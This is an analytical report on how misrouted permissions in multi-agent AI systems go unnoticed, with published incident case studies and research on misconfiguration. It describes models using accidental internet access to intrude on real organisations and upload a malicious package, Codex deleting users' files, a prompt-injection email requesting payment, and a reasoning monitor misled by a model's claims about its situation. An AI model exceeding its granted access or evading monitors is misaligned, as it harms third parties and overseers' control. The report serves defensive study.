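# Why misrouted permissions in multi-agent AI systems go unnoticed for days

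## What is privilege misrouting, and how does authority travel between agents?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a file system, a database or a payment service. In a multi-agent system, several agents share a task. One of them, or an ordinary program, serves as the orchestrator, which splits the task and hands the parts to workers that vendors often call subagents. Every worker needs some authority to do its part, and that authority has to reach it along with the work. Privilege misrouting happens when authority, or a task that needs special authority, reaches an agent that nobody meant to have it, and no component raises an error.

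Such a fault can remain in a working system for days because a worker with too much access still finishes its task, while one with too little is refused and stops. Engineers have three established ways to look for faults of this general kind. Configuration validation checks settings against rules or tests before they take effect. A canary release applies a change to a small share of traffic first and compares that share with the rest. Engineers can add planted test requests to check that the system refuses them as it should. Invariant checks automatically test, while the system runs, a condition that must always hold.

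There is little direct evidence of privilege misrouting, partly because multi-agent systems are new. Few documented cases fit the definition exactly, and much of the argument about it relies on analogy with older software. For *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted companies in several industries and found that deliberate coordination among agents was still rare in mid-2026. Coding was the exception, because commercial coding tools already start several workers in parallel. Elsewhere, a router typically passes a customer's query, with its whole context, to a single specialist agent, which leaves little room for misunderstanding.

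### The parts of a deployment

A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, turns that text into actions and feeds the results back, so that the agent can plan, act, observe and try again. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model receives a list of tool definitions and emits a structured call, which the host software executes. The result may shape what the model does next. The paper defines a tool invocation as any such request that makes an outside system read, write, compute or transmit something. Looking up an invoice therefore needs authority, just as paying it does.

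A credential is the token or key a tool uses to identify whose authority a call carries. The simplest kind is a static key that works for whoever holds it, so the service receiving it can't distinguish the intended agent from any other holder. Tokens under OAuth, the common standard for letting a program act on a user's behalf, are only slightly narrower. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a token that grants permission to send email but carries no information about the task, the recipient or the agents that passed the work along. A valid credential establishes an identity, but many services never check whether the user's grant covers this action for this task.

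An agent's effective permission is what it can do at run time, regardless of its written role. An agent instructed to "look at invoices only" has effective permission to pay if its calls carry a payments key.

Logs are seldom complete. In the version of its hosted agent service that the AI company Anthropic describes in *Multiagent sessions*, the main log is a condensed view that shows when each worker starts and ends and when a tool waits for permission. The full activity is in a separate thread for each worker. In guidance from July 2026, Microsoft lists what a useful record needs: the agent's identity, the role it used, the effective scope, the resource, the action, the user behind the request, the time, and an identifier that links the orchestrator's step to the tool call and the system behind it. Without those fields, investigators may learn which tool ran but not under whose authority.

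### One request, from user to tool call

*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of test tasks for multi-agent systems, includes a request that a finance department might well make. The system must validate the pending vendor payments and prepare the batch, but issue no payments until the user approves. Suppose the request goes to a system on Anthropic's platform, which the company documents in some detail.

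The customer's software grants authority when it opens a session and attaches one or more vaults, which store an end user's credentials. The developer who wrote that software therefore chooses the authority for everything that follows. According to Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration*, the credentials in a vault apply to every agent's thread in the session.

The orchestrator then reads the request, splits it into parts and picks a worker for each. A predefined worker has its own instructions, tools and list of tool servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents over a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol. Picking a worker therefore also means choosing a set of powers, and at this step a language model makes that choice.

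Some authority reaches workers as a copy. The orchestrator can create a worker on the spot, called an "inline" agent, which inherits the tools and servers of the agent that the session runs. Anthropic warns developers that trimming a list does not limit inline agents; they have to switch inline agents off. For predefined workers, the orchestrator uses a snapshot that the platform takes when somebody creates or updates the orchestrator. If an administrator later removes a server from a worker's definition, the orchestrator keeps using the older version until somebody also updates its list of workers.

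In a handoff, one agent passes a task to another, along with its context and authority. Each worker on this platform keeps its own conversation history, so most of its information about what the user wants comes from the orchestrator's message. The instruction "issue nothing until the user approves" affects the worker's behaviour only if the orchestrator copies it into that message. Surapani and colleagues note that each further handoff can compress or lose context, until a tool call carries a credential that identifies the running program but not the user.

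The worker's model produces a tool call that contains a name and some arguments but no credential, so the platform has to look one up. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a proxy that receives a token representing the session, fetches the matching credential from the vault and calls the outside service itself. According to Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults*, the platform compares the tool server's address with the address stored beside each credential, and if several vaults contain a match, it uses the first. The platform does not test a credential before the session runs, and it repeats the lookup periodically so that a replacement takes effect without a restart. OpenAI also selects credentials by server address, and lets the developer name one when several match.

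This arrangement keeps secrets out of reach of code that a hijacked model might write, but it also leaves the worker unable to detect that its call used the wrong credential. The lookup doesn't use the worker's role, so two workers that list the same server get the same credential by design. Workers' access differs only by the servers listed in their definitions.

The request finally reaches the service that holds the money or the records, which checks the credential, carries out the action and returns a result. Surapani and colleagues observe that this check often covers only the holder of the credential, not the chain of agents behind the call. Microsoft advises that downstream tools recheck role and scope on every call rather than rely on the orchestrator's checks.

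### Three forms of misrouting

Authority can go astray at any of these points, and the results fall into three forms.

In the wrong-credential form, the right agent has the right task but uses someone else's credential to make its call. This usually happens when the system looks up a credential without checking the details that distinguish one caller from another. A review of the agent's instructions, tools and task would find nothing wrong.

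An over-privileged worker is a different problem. Its task is legitimate and it uses its own credential, but it has far more access than the task needs. For example, an inline agent might inherit all of its orchestrator's tools just to summarise one document. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) treats it as common practice for developers to issue one broad credential to the lead agent and pass it unchanged to the workers. Dantuluri and Sundi ran a scripted agent in LangGraph and read the code of CrewAI and AutoGen. They found that none of these three widely used toolkits for building agents has a built-in limit on delegated authority, so developers have to add one. In their simulation, a compromised worker with the broad credential could reach all 8,100 actions in the environment, while its own sub-task covered 1.5 on average. Both authors work for a company that sells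 a remedy, and the two numbers follow from how they built the simulation, so the numbers illustrate the gap but don't measure it in real deployments. The finding about the toolkits is more reliable because anyone can check it against the code.

In the lost-restriction form, a restriction the user set is weakened or absent by the time the task reaches the agent that acts under it. Xu and colleagues call this "authorization drift". They classify the restriction at each handoff as preserved, weakened or absent in the context that the next agent receives. A handoff that treats a condition as already satisfied ("the user has approved") counts as weakened. Drift can occur even when the credential and the choice of worker are exactly as the operator configured them. A payments worker, for example, is supposed to be able to pay, but its context may lack the user's instruction to wait.

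Under the rule of attenuation, a handoff may keep or narrow authority but never widen it. A lost restriction breaks this rule, and so does a wrong credential that grants more access than the worker's own. An over-privileged worker does not necessarily break it, because an orchestrator that passes on its own broad access unchanged has widened nothing. It does violate least privilege, the principle that an agent should have only the access its task needs. The three forms can also be found in different places. A wrong credential shows up, if at all, in the record of which key a call carried. An over-privileged worker is visible in the configuration before any call. Somebody can find a lost restriction only by comparing the text of the handoff with the user's request. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, a survey of multi-agent security, that each exchange in such a system may be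 valid while the whole run is unsafe, because a summary or delegation dropped the purpose or authority that a later decision needed.

"Privilege misrouting" is a working label, not an established term. The closest related term is Surapani and colleagues' "authority drift", which describes an effective permission that ends up broader, harder to attribute or longer-lived than the grant at the start of the task. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) introduces "constraint drift" for safety restrictions that lose their force as agents pass work along. It holds that a restriction has force only if it is present at the point of action, is tied to the authority in use, can be checked against the action's effect, and can be reconstructed afterwards. In an earlier *SoK*, Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) use "trust-authorization mismatch" for fixed permissions that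 do not follow an agent's changing trustworthiness, though they mostly discuss attacks. None of these terms refers specifically to the wrong-credential form or requires that every call succeed.

### The confused deputy, attacks and disobedience

The problem is older than language models. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), the software architect Norm Hardy told the "nearly true" story of a compiler at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The staff later wanted the compiler to collect usage statistics, so they gave it a licence to write in its own directory, which also held the company's billing file. A user named the billing file as the place for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it. Hardy argued that the compiler held authority from two sources, its user and its licence, and had no way to keep them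 apart. In his view, the code that wrote the output was correct until the staff added the licence.

An agent is in the same position as the compiler whenever it uses an operator's credentials to act for a user. Reid and colleagues use Hardy's term, "confused deputy", for cases where an agent that lacks a permission sends its request to an agent that has it, and the second agent treats the request as authorized. They add that developers generally do not train models to question the authority behind a prompt.

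Privilege misrouting is a fault in how a system passes permissions between agents, whether or not anyone exploits it. Most writing on confused deputies assumes an attacker. Surapani and colleagues trace a typical case, in which a user asks for a summary of the invoices in an inbox and one email contains hidden text that requests a payment. The orchestrator passes the request to a finance worker without the read-only limit, and the payment service accepts a valid credential. The hostile email requires an attacker, but the limit would be missing even if the inbox were clean.

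Privilege misrouting also differs from disobedience. An agent disobeys when it has a restriction in its context and deliberately violates it or looks for a way around it. Better training might prevent that, but a faulty lookup can still give an obedient worker the wrong key. The distinction is less clear when a restriction is lost in a handoff. An orchestrator that leaves out "issue nothing yet" may have summarised badly, or may have dropped the words because the task is easier to finish without them, and the handoff text doesn't show which.

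### A running example

The following deployment and its numbers are invented. A company's orchestrator directs a reader, a drafter and a payments worker. The reader looks up invoices, purchase orders and supplier records. The drafter writes payment proposals in a shared workspace, which requires no credential. The payments worker pays approved invoices. Its credential covers everything the reader's does and also lets it access suppliers' bank details, change records and release money. Together, the workers make 20,000 delegated calls a day.

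To save time, the system keeps recent credentials in a short-term cache, filed by workflow and worker role. Then an engineer changes the configuration, and the cache starts filing credentials by workflow alone. No payments fail, because the payments worker always obtains a fresh credential before it pays, and the cache only keeps a copy. The reader, however, uses whatever credential the cache holds for its workflow. Nearly all reading happens before payment, when the cache still holds the reader's own credential. But the orchestrator occasionally sends the reader back after a payment to fetch a receipt or confirm a balance, and that call carries the payments credential.

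This happens in 0.5% of delegated calls, or 100 a day. In 96 of them, the wrong credential makes no difference because the reader requests something it is allowed to see anyway. In the other four, or one in every 5,000 delegated calls, the reader does something the service would have refused under the reader's own credential, such as opening a supplier's bank details or correcting a record it was only supposed to check. The service returns success for all 100 calls.

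The example shows the wrong-credential form, but the same deployment could produce the others. The orchestrator might give a reading task to the payments worker (an over-privileged worker), or pass on "prepare the batch and wait for approval" as "complete the batch" (a lost restriction).

Three moments matter for the length of the delay:

- Fault introduced: the changed cache setting takes effect.
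- Fault exercised: a call first has an outcome that the correct permissions would have prevented. Here that is the first of the four daily calls, not the first call with the wrong key.
- Fault recognised: someone able to act on it understands that the permissions are wrong.

A fault that has been introduced but not yet exercised is a latent error, which has no visible effect until a later event exercises it. This stage is short in the example. If calls arrive evenly around the clock, a wrong credential goes out about every 15 minutes, and a call that exercises the fault comes about every six hours. A silent failure follows, during which the automated indicators stay normal. The detection delay includes both stages because it runs from introduction to recognition. The reader's written role stays the same throughout, although its effective permission has changed. Engineers call a growing difference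 between the declared setup and the running one configuration drift.

The fault in Hardy's compiler went through the same stages. The staff introduced it when they gave the compiler its licence, and a user exercised it by naming the billing file. Hardy does not record how long anyone took to notice, but the loss of a company's billing data is hard to miss. When the reader opens a supplier's bank details, by contrast, the record does not change, so there is no missing data to notice.

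## How long have such errors stayed hidden in real AI systems?

In the published cases closest to privilege misrouting, the error stayed hidden for between eight days and about eleven months while the systems kept working. None matches the running example, in which one worker calls a service with another worker's key. In some, an agent or a customer got access that nobody meant to give. In others, requests went to the wrong servers, or a safeguard failed to cover the people it should have.

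An organisation that discovers an old fault often knows when the fault first did damage but not when someone introduced it, so counting from the first damage gives a minimum for how long the fault stayed hidden. Reports also tend to give the date of the repair rather than the date when someone understood the problem, and counting up to the repair gives a maximum.

### Requests on the wrong servers

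The fullest public account is of a routing fault that did not involve permissions. On August 5, 2025, some requests for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 model began going to servers configured for an upcoming version that accepts much longer inputs. According to McAllister's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), Anthropic's own report, the fault affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads traffic across machines, sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Engineers corrected the routing logic on September 4, 30 days after the fault began, and finished rolling out the fix by September 18.

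Misrouted requests still got answers, though often worse ones. The routing was "sticky", so after one request went to the wrong server, the follow-up messages usually went there too. Some people therefore had poor answers throughout a session while others had no trouble. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted. On Amazon's cloud platform, the share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 0.18%, and on Google's it stayed below 0.0004%. A fault that affects under 1% of requests can still reach a large share of users, because a heavy user sends many requests and is affected if even one is misrouted.

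Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics did not detect the problem. The company said its evaluations missed what users were reporting partly because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Privacy controls often prevented engineers from examining the conversations that users were complaining about. Anthropic also had no reliable way to connect online complaints with recent changes to its infrastructure. Complaints jumped on August 29, the day of the load-balancing change, but nobody at the company immediately linked the two.

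Users eventually supplied the evidence. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, by late August developers were posting examples of poor answers on Reddit, X and YouTube, and some suspected the company of quietly changing its models. In *Model output quality* (2025), the running notice on its status page, Anthropic thanks users for "detailed community reports" that helped engineers isolate the faults.

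The fault may have stayed hidden for 24 days because it was rare, and come to light within a week because it became common. The timing fits this explanation, but two other faults began in the same week, and users were complaining about the effects of all three. McAllister reports that each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another.

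On August 25, a misconfiguration on one type of server began causing Claude to occasionally insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code. Anthropic identified the cause and reversed the change on September 2, eight days later. A stray Thai character is easy to notice and to describe in a complaint, which may be why this fault was fixed much faster than the routing error.

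The other error was latent in the strict sense. A bug in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a chip, sometimes removed the most probable next word from consideration. In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers added a workaround for what they thought was a different, smaller problem, and it happened to mask the bug. In late August 2025 they rewrote the surrounding code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the original cause. By then the bug had been present for at least eight months without visible effect. Once exposed, it degraded answers for about nine days before Anthropic rolled back the change on the first affected model. It was still hard to diagnose, because its behaviour changed depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on.

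InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that Anthropic promised to make its evaluations more sensitive and run them in more places. Its tests were still not sensitive enough the following spring. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic released an instruction that limited the length of Claude's replies, after weeks of internal testing showed no loss of quality. InfoQ (2026) reports that broader tests during a later investigation found a 3% drop in quality, and that Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

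The 2025 episode is only an analogy for privilege misrouting. It shows how long a fault can last when a system sends work to the wrong place and still returns a result. In one respect, the fault was easier to find than a misrouted permission would be, because users received worse answers and could complain, whereas the reader in the running example returns the same receipt whichever key it uses.

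### A safeguard switched off for the wrong people

The longest such error on record stayed hidden for about eleven months. Anthropic uses classifiers, separate programs that inspect conversations and can block them, to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. It first released models with this protection in May 2025, but until April 2026 the classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors chat with the models and rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which draws on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, puts the traffic at about 133 million exchanges by some 50,000 people. Outside vendors had vetted those people, and many of the vendors had weak screening.

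The cause was a single configuration switch that Anthropic intended for internal use but that also applied to the contractor platforms. It turned off both the blocking and the logging of suspicious traffic, so engineers watching the logs would have seen no flagged conversations from these platforms, just as if no contractor had ever asked a dangerous question.

A formal review also missed the gap. In a February 2026 risk report, nine months after the gap began, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misuse or misbehaviour but did not treat the contractor platforms as a place where such harm could arise. It has since revised its rating of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low". The Next Web does not explain what led Anthropic to discover the fault in April.

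To find out whether anyone had exploited the gap, Anthropic had one of its models read every message that people had sent through the platforms during the period. The model marked 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from deliberate safety testing, and 62 from other users. Staff read those 62 and a sample of 30 from the safety testing, and found no clearly concerning misuse, so the gap probably did little harm. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that the discovery made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely. That inference is reasonable, because the fault had left no trace in the usual records.

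This case is closer to privilege misrouting than the server fault was, because an exemption from a safeguard is a kind of permission, and this one reached people nobody had meant to exempt. But those people were human contractors, and no agent passed anything to another agent.

On the same platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key that gave them access to models outside their assigned work. They acted deliberately, so this was an attack rather than a silent misrouting, but the access still lasted several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it included Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models, with no biological classifiers running. Anthropic learned of the problem only when someone outside the company sent a tip in April 2026, and contained it within 90 minutes.

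### Network access that nobody meant to grant

Two cases fit the definition of privilege misrouting more closely, because the recipients were AI agents. Both occurred in security testing, where researchers give a model a simulated network to break into.

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported that machines in the environment of a testing partner, Irregular, had been connected to the real internet by mistake. Claude's written role contradicted its effective permission, because its instructions said it had no internet access but the machines gave it access. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. That is about one run in 23,500, and a test engineer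 looking at the results of the other runs would have had little reason to suspect anything.

The first report dated the earliest of these incidents to April. Anthropic later moved the date back to January 2026, after its staff found an earlier incident in transcripts that the July review had missed. They found it in August while assembling records for METR, an independent evaluation group. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* also dates the discovery to August. If one misconfiguration caused all the incidents, it went unrecognised for about six months, from January to the review of July 23 and 24. The January incident stayed hidden for about seven months. Both figures are minimums, since nobody has published when the machines first went online.

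Anthropic had the evidence for much of this time. All six runs reached the same company, and in four of them the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the target was a real system. But *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic reviewed only a sample of transcripts for most tests of this kind, and only after the fact. Anthropic had also relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, which contained the error.

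Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations named in its July report, and neither had detected the intrusion. An automated check did lead the public registry of Python software to remove a malicious package about an hour after a model uploaded it, but 15 systems had already downloaded and run it. The removal did not alert Anthropic that its test machines were online.

OpenAI's announcement on July 21 that its own models had escaped a test environment prompted Anthropic to begin a review two days later. Anthropic suspended all its security tests that day and had identified the three incidents by the next. The fault had lasted for months, but it took only about a day to find once Anthropic looked for it specifically. The July review used an AI agent to search for relevant transcripts, and the agent missed the batch that contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then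 scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude read the 9.2 million that showed them. That search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

The company also tested its newer monitors on these incidents. The monitors that block actions as they happen caught them reliably. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the malicious package incident, because the model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated this as true. A check that relies on an agent's description of its situation can therefore raise no alarm while the agent uses access it should not have.

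The other case is recent, and how long the error stayed hidden is unknown. On December 1, 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network it built as its hardest test of hacking ability. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run. The models had started with more access than the designers intended. According to the technical report, quoted by Zorz (2026) in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, an error in a router let a model fake connections that seemed to come from inside the network. The model could use these connections to reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines on the network's outer edge.

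AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, with help from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre on the security architecture. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) mentions threat modelling and an expert review of the design. But a design review can approve the plan for a router and miss that the installed router behaves differently. The results didn't clearly reveal the error either. The test was meant to find out whether a model could break in, so a successful break-in looked like a finding about the model. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt despite the head start, which shows that the error alone did not guarantee a break-in.

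Neither Zorz nor Thesis9 gives the date when AISI noticed the router error, so the delay cannot be calculated. The only certainty is that the error affected the published results, which include 23 completed runs by the two successful models, with a median length of 15 hours for one and 43 hours for the other. AISI plans to test outside and inside starting points separately in the next version.

Neither case involved a handoff. The access came with the machine or the network, and Anthropic states that each of its incidents involved a single instance of Claude working alone.

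### One customer's data in another customer's session

Asana, which sells project-management software, released a server on May 1, 2025, that let its customers' AI tools read and change their projects through the Model Context Protocol. A bug in the server could show one organisation's data to users from another. According to UpGuard (2025), which quotes Asana's notice to customers, Asana identified the bug on June 4, took the server offline and corrected the code, and told potentially affected customers on June 16. The bug appears to have been in the first release. If so, it went unrecognised for 34 days, and customers learned of it 46 days after it began.

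Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) reports that about 1,000 customers were affected. The exposed material could have included task details, project information, comments and uploaded files. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* describes the episode as a month of leaks, which overstates the evidence. Asana had found no sign that anyone had viewed another organisation's data, but it asked customers to check what they had retrieved in recent weeks and delete anything that was not theirs. That request suggests that the company's own records did not show whether anyone had viewed such data.

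Of the published cases, the Asana bug most resembles the wrong-credential form. A legitimate user made a legitimate request, and the server could answer it with material that belonged to somebody else. Asana said that limits on what each user could see still applied, so at least some permission checks worked even though the separation between customers failed. The public accounts don't describe the faulty code or how Asana found the bug, and they don't establish whether the server picked the wrong credential, reused a stored answer or made some other mistake.

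A fault present from the first release is also harder to detect. Engineers who suspect a recent change may find the problem by comparing the system's behaviour before and after it, but Asana's server had no earlier, correct version to compare against.

### Faults that people noticed quickly

Some permission problems in agent systems surface quickly. In July 2026, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, deleted users' files, and the users noticed at once because they were using those files. Later retellings have embellished the story. In OpenAI's narrower account, the deletions happened in full-access mode, without the sandbox that normally restricts which files an agent can touch. The agent had more power than its task needed, but its permissions had not been misrouted, because full access is what that mode provides.

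At Meta in March 2026, someone acted on an agent's advice, which led to wider access than the company intended. The excess access lasted only a short time. The agent itself had changed nothing, and the person's action was recent and could be examined and reversed.

These two cases are a poor comparison for the faults that went unnoticed for a long time, since they differ in many ways besides visibility. But they show that permission faults in agent systems are not always slow to surface. The eight-day fault with the stray characters also suggests this, because its symptom was obvious to anyone who saw it.

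### Who noticed, and who needed to know

When records show how a misconfiguration was discovered, the first useful signal never came from an existing alarm. Users complained about the misrouted requests. A competitor's announcement prompted the search that found the connected test machines, and preparations for an outside investigation uncovered the January incident. An outsider reported the contractors' API key.

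Organisations can also find such faults by looking for them unprompted. AISI has used AI agents to attack its own research platform. It first had a coding agent review the source code. It then gave an autonomous agent an ordinary researcher's access and told it to cross permission boundaries in a staging environment, a copy used for testing. The weaknesses it found there also applied to the production environment. In August 2026, Anthropic ran automated monitors over its recent internal tests and found several further misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to the compromise of an outside system.

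An error can go unaddressed after someone notices it if the news does not reach the people who can act on it. OpenAI's incident of July 2026 illustrates this problem, although it was not a misconfiguration. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an internal team observed warning signs in late May. The people who led the response to a security incident on July 5, at least five weeks later, did not know what those signs meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company as admitting that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The delay is much longer when measured to the point at which the responders understood the problem than when measured to the first observation.

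Anthropic describes a milder version of this in its training systems. Automated monitors flagged some training tasks as faulty, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false alarms, and the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. Dismissing an alarm may also reassure the next person who looks.

### What the record can support

The connected test machines and AISI's router error meet the definition of privilege misrouting, though the access came from the environment. Asana's bug nearly matches, but its mechanism is unknown. The inactive classifiers are a close analogue that involved people, and the misrouted Sonnet 4 requests are an analogue in which no authority moved. None of these cases shows authority being misrouted when an orchestrator hands a task to a worker. Evidence of that has to come from elsewhere, such as a study of silent failures in one agent runtime, which is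 mainly relevant to invariant checks.

The published cases are also a selected sample. A company that finds and repairs a permission fault within an hour has little reason to publish, so short delays are probably underrepresented. Faults that nobody has found yet have no recorded delay, so the longest delays are missing too. Nobody knows which omission is larger. The average published delay is therefore weak evidence of the typical delay, but the individual cases do show that faults can go unnoticed for a month or more even at well-resourced companies.

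Anthropic features prominently in the list because it published its findings, partly to prompt other developers to check for the same gaps. According to The Next Web, no rival has released anything comparable about its own safeguards, so a count of incidents by company would mostly measure willingness to report them.

In the table, "at least" marks a count from the first known effect, and "up to" marks a count that runs to the repair.

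| Case | Began | Recognised | Delay | What brought it to light | What had stayed normal | Relation to privilege misrouting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 requests on the wrong servers | August 5, 2025 | By September 4, 2025 | Up to 30 days | User complaints | Benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics | Analogue: no authority involved |
| Stray characters in Claude's output | August 25, 2025 | By September 2, 2025 | Up to 8 days | User complaints | Internal evaluations | Analogue: no authority involved |
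| Compiler bug behind a workaround | Present by December 2024, exposed in late August 2025 | By early September 2025 | At least 8 months latent, then about 9 days | User complaints | Internal evaluations | Analogue: a latent error |
| Classifiers inactive on contractor platforms | May 2025 | April 2026 | About 11 months | Not published | Logs of flagged traffic (switched off), February 2026 risk report | Close analogue: the recipients were people |
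| Contractors' API key | Several weeks before the tip | April 2026 | Several weeks | Outside tip | Not published | Deliberate misuse of a credential |
| Test machines connected to the internet | January 2026 or earlier | July 23–24, 2026 | At least about 6 months | Review after OpenAI's disclosure | Sampled transcript reviews, monitoring at two affected organisations | Fits, but without a handoff |
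| Asana's MCP server | May 1, 2025 | June 4, 2025 | 34 days | Not published | Limits on each user's access | Near match to the wrong-credential form |
| Router error in AISI's test network | Not published | By December 1, 2026 | Unknown | Not published | Expert review of the design | Fits, but without a handoff |
| Access widened on an agent's advice at Meta | March 2026 | March 2026 | Short | Not published | Not published | Contrast: access followed from advice |
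| Codex file deletions | July 2026 | July 2026 | Almost none | Users missed their files | Nothing: the damage was visible | Contrast: excessive access, not misrouted |

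## What do studies of misconfigured production systems predict?

Researchers have studied misconfigured databases, web servers and storage systems for more than twenty years. Multi-agent systems have no comparable record, so the older studies are the best available guide to what a misrouted permission will look like. They support four predictions:

1. The faulty setting will look valid.
2. It will do nothing until the system uses a rare path.
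3. It will sit at the boundary between components.
4. No error message will name it.

Part of this is true by definition, because privilege misrouting excludes any fault that raises an error, such as a setting that the software rejects at startup. The studies add evidence about how common faults that raise no error are in ordinary systems and how they arise. Some of their findings also count against the predictions.

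### Valid values that do the wrong thing

An automatic checker can reject a port number that contains a letter, but it can't reject a well-formed port number that is wrong unless somebody has told it which port is right. *An Empirical Study on Configuration Errors in Commercial and Open Source Systems* (Yin, Ma and colleagues, 2011) counts how often each kind of mistake occurs in 546 real misconfigurations. A commercial storage system with thousands of customers accounted for 309 of them, and the other 237 came from the operating system CentOS, the database MySQL, the Apache web server and the directory service OpenLDAP.

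Between 70.0% and 85.5% of the misconfigurations, depending on the system, were mistakes in setting a parameter (a named option with a value). Of these, 38.1% to 53.7% had an illegal value, one that clearly broke some format or rule, and the remaining 46.3% to 61.9% had a legal one. Multiplying the share of parameter mistakes by the share with legal values gives a rough estimate that between a third and a half of all the misconfigurations were legal values that did not do what the administrator wanted.

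In *Automated Reasoning and Detection of Specious Configuration in Large Systems*, Hu, Huang and Huang (2020) studied one kind of misconfiguration, valid settings that make a production system unexpectedly slow. They call these settings "specious" and describe them as a continuing problem in production services.

*Rethinking Software Misconfigurations in the Real World* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) draws on a larger collection. The researchers started with 168,054 questions and issue reports about MySQL, PHP, Apache, Nginx, PostgreSQL, Hadoop and other software, and used a keyword search to reduce these to 2,313. They read them all and kept the 772 that had an accepted answer and could be resolved by changing the configuration. Two people classified each case independently, with a third helping to settle disagreements, and they arrived at four root causes.

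| Root cause | What goes wrong | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint violation | The setting breaks a rule that the developers laid down | 171 | A MySQL read buffer is larger than the biggest packet MySQL allows |
| Resource unavailability | The software can't find or use the file, port or machine that the setting names | 272 | Apache tries to connect to a port where no program is listening |
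| Component integration error | A component is missing or has the wrong version | 100 | Nginx needs a newer version of a security library than the one installed |
| Semantic misinterpretation | The user changes the wrong option, or gives the right option an unsuitable value | 259 | A user raises PHP's upload limit, but a lower limit in Nginx still applies |

The four counts add up to 802, which is 30 more than the number of cases, so the shares are approximate.

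Semantic misinterpretation is the category closest to a misrouted permission. In one case, a MySQL user wanted to stop the database from accepting network connections and disabled the two lines that set its port and address. MySQL fell back to its default network settings. The user needed the "skip-networking" option instead. The configuration file was valid, but it did not impose the restriction the user thought it did.

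*Early Detection of Configuration Errors to Reduce Failure Damage* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2016) cites research at Facebook in which 42% of the configuration errors behind high-impact incidents were "obvious" ones, such as typos. This suggests that simple checks would catch some harmful settings, though they would miss typos that produce valid values.

The first prediction applies well to the ordinary software around an agent. A credential cache or a list of tool servers has the same kinds of settings as a database, and engineers edit them in the same way. The switch that turned off Anthropic's biological classifiers on its contractor platforms was a valid setting that applied too widely. The figures are less useful for instructions in plain language. "Prepare the batch and wait for approval" and "complete the batch" are both acceptable English, so a parser would have no grounds to reject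 either. An instruction that has lost a restriction will therefore nearly always look valid, but counts of legal and illegal database settings can't be used to estimate how often an orchestrator loses one.

### Errors that wait for a rare path

Many programs read a setting only when they need it, so a mistake in a setting needed only during a backup or a breakdown can stay in the file through weeks of normal operation. Xu and colleagues call this a latent configuration error and looked for the conditions that allow it in six widely used systems: HDFS, YARN and HBase, which store and process large datasets, plus Apache, MySQL and the web proxy Squid.

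The researchers selected 182 settings that control reliability features, such as backup, error handling and failover (switching to a spare machine when the main one breaks down). For each setting, they compared the code that checks it at startup with the code that uses it later, looking for mistakes that would pass the check but break the later code. They then planted those mistakes, started the system and forced the rare event that would trigger the feature. In HDFS, for example, they killed the active controlling server to see whether the spare would take over.

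The systems had no dedicated startup check for 107 of the 182 settings (59%), with the share ranging from 14.0% in MySQL to 93.2% in HDFS. They did not use 43 of the 182 (24%) at all during startup. The 37 settings (20.3%) that were neither checked nor used at startup were open to latent errors. This last share would probably be lower for settings in general, because the study was designed to cover features that a healthy system seldom uses.

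In one Squid failure, an administrator had entered a path to a program that did not exist. Squid used the path only when it rotated its log files, so the mistake surfaced after days of operation, and it tied up the processor for more than seven hours. Diagnosis took another 48 hours and involved 26 rounds of messages, five collections of logs and two incorrect patches. The developers then added a startup check that the path existed, but the check still missed other mistakes, such as a file with the wrong permissions.

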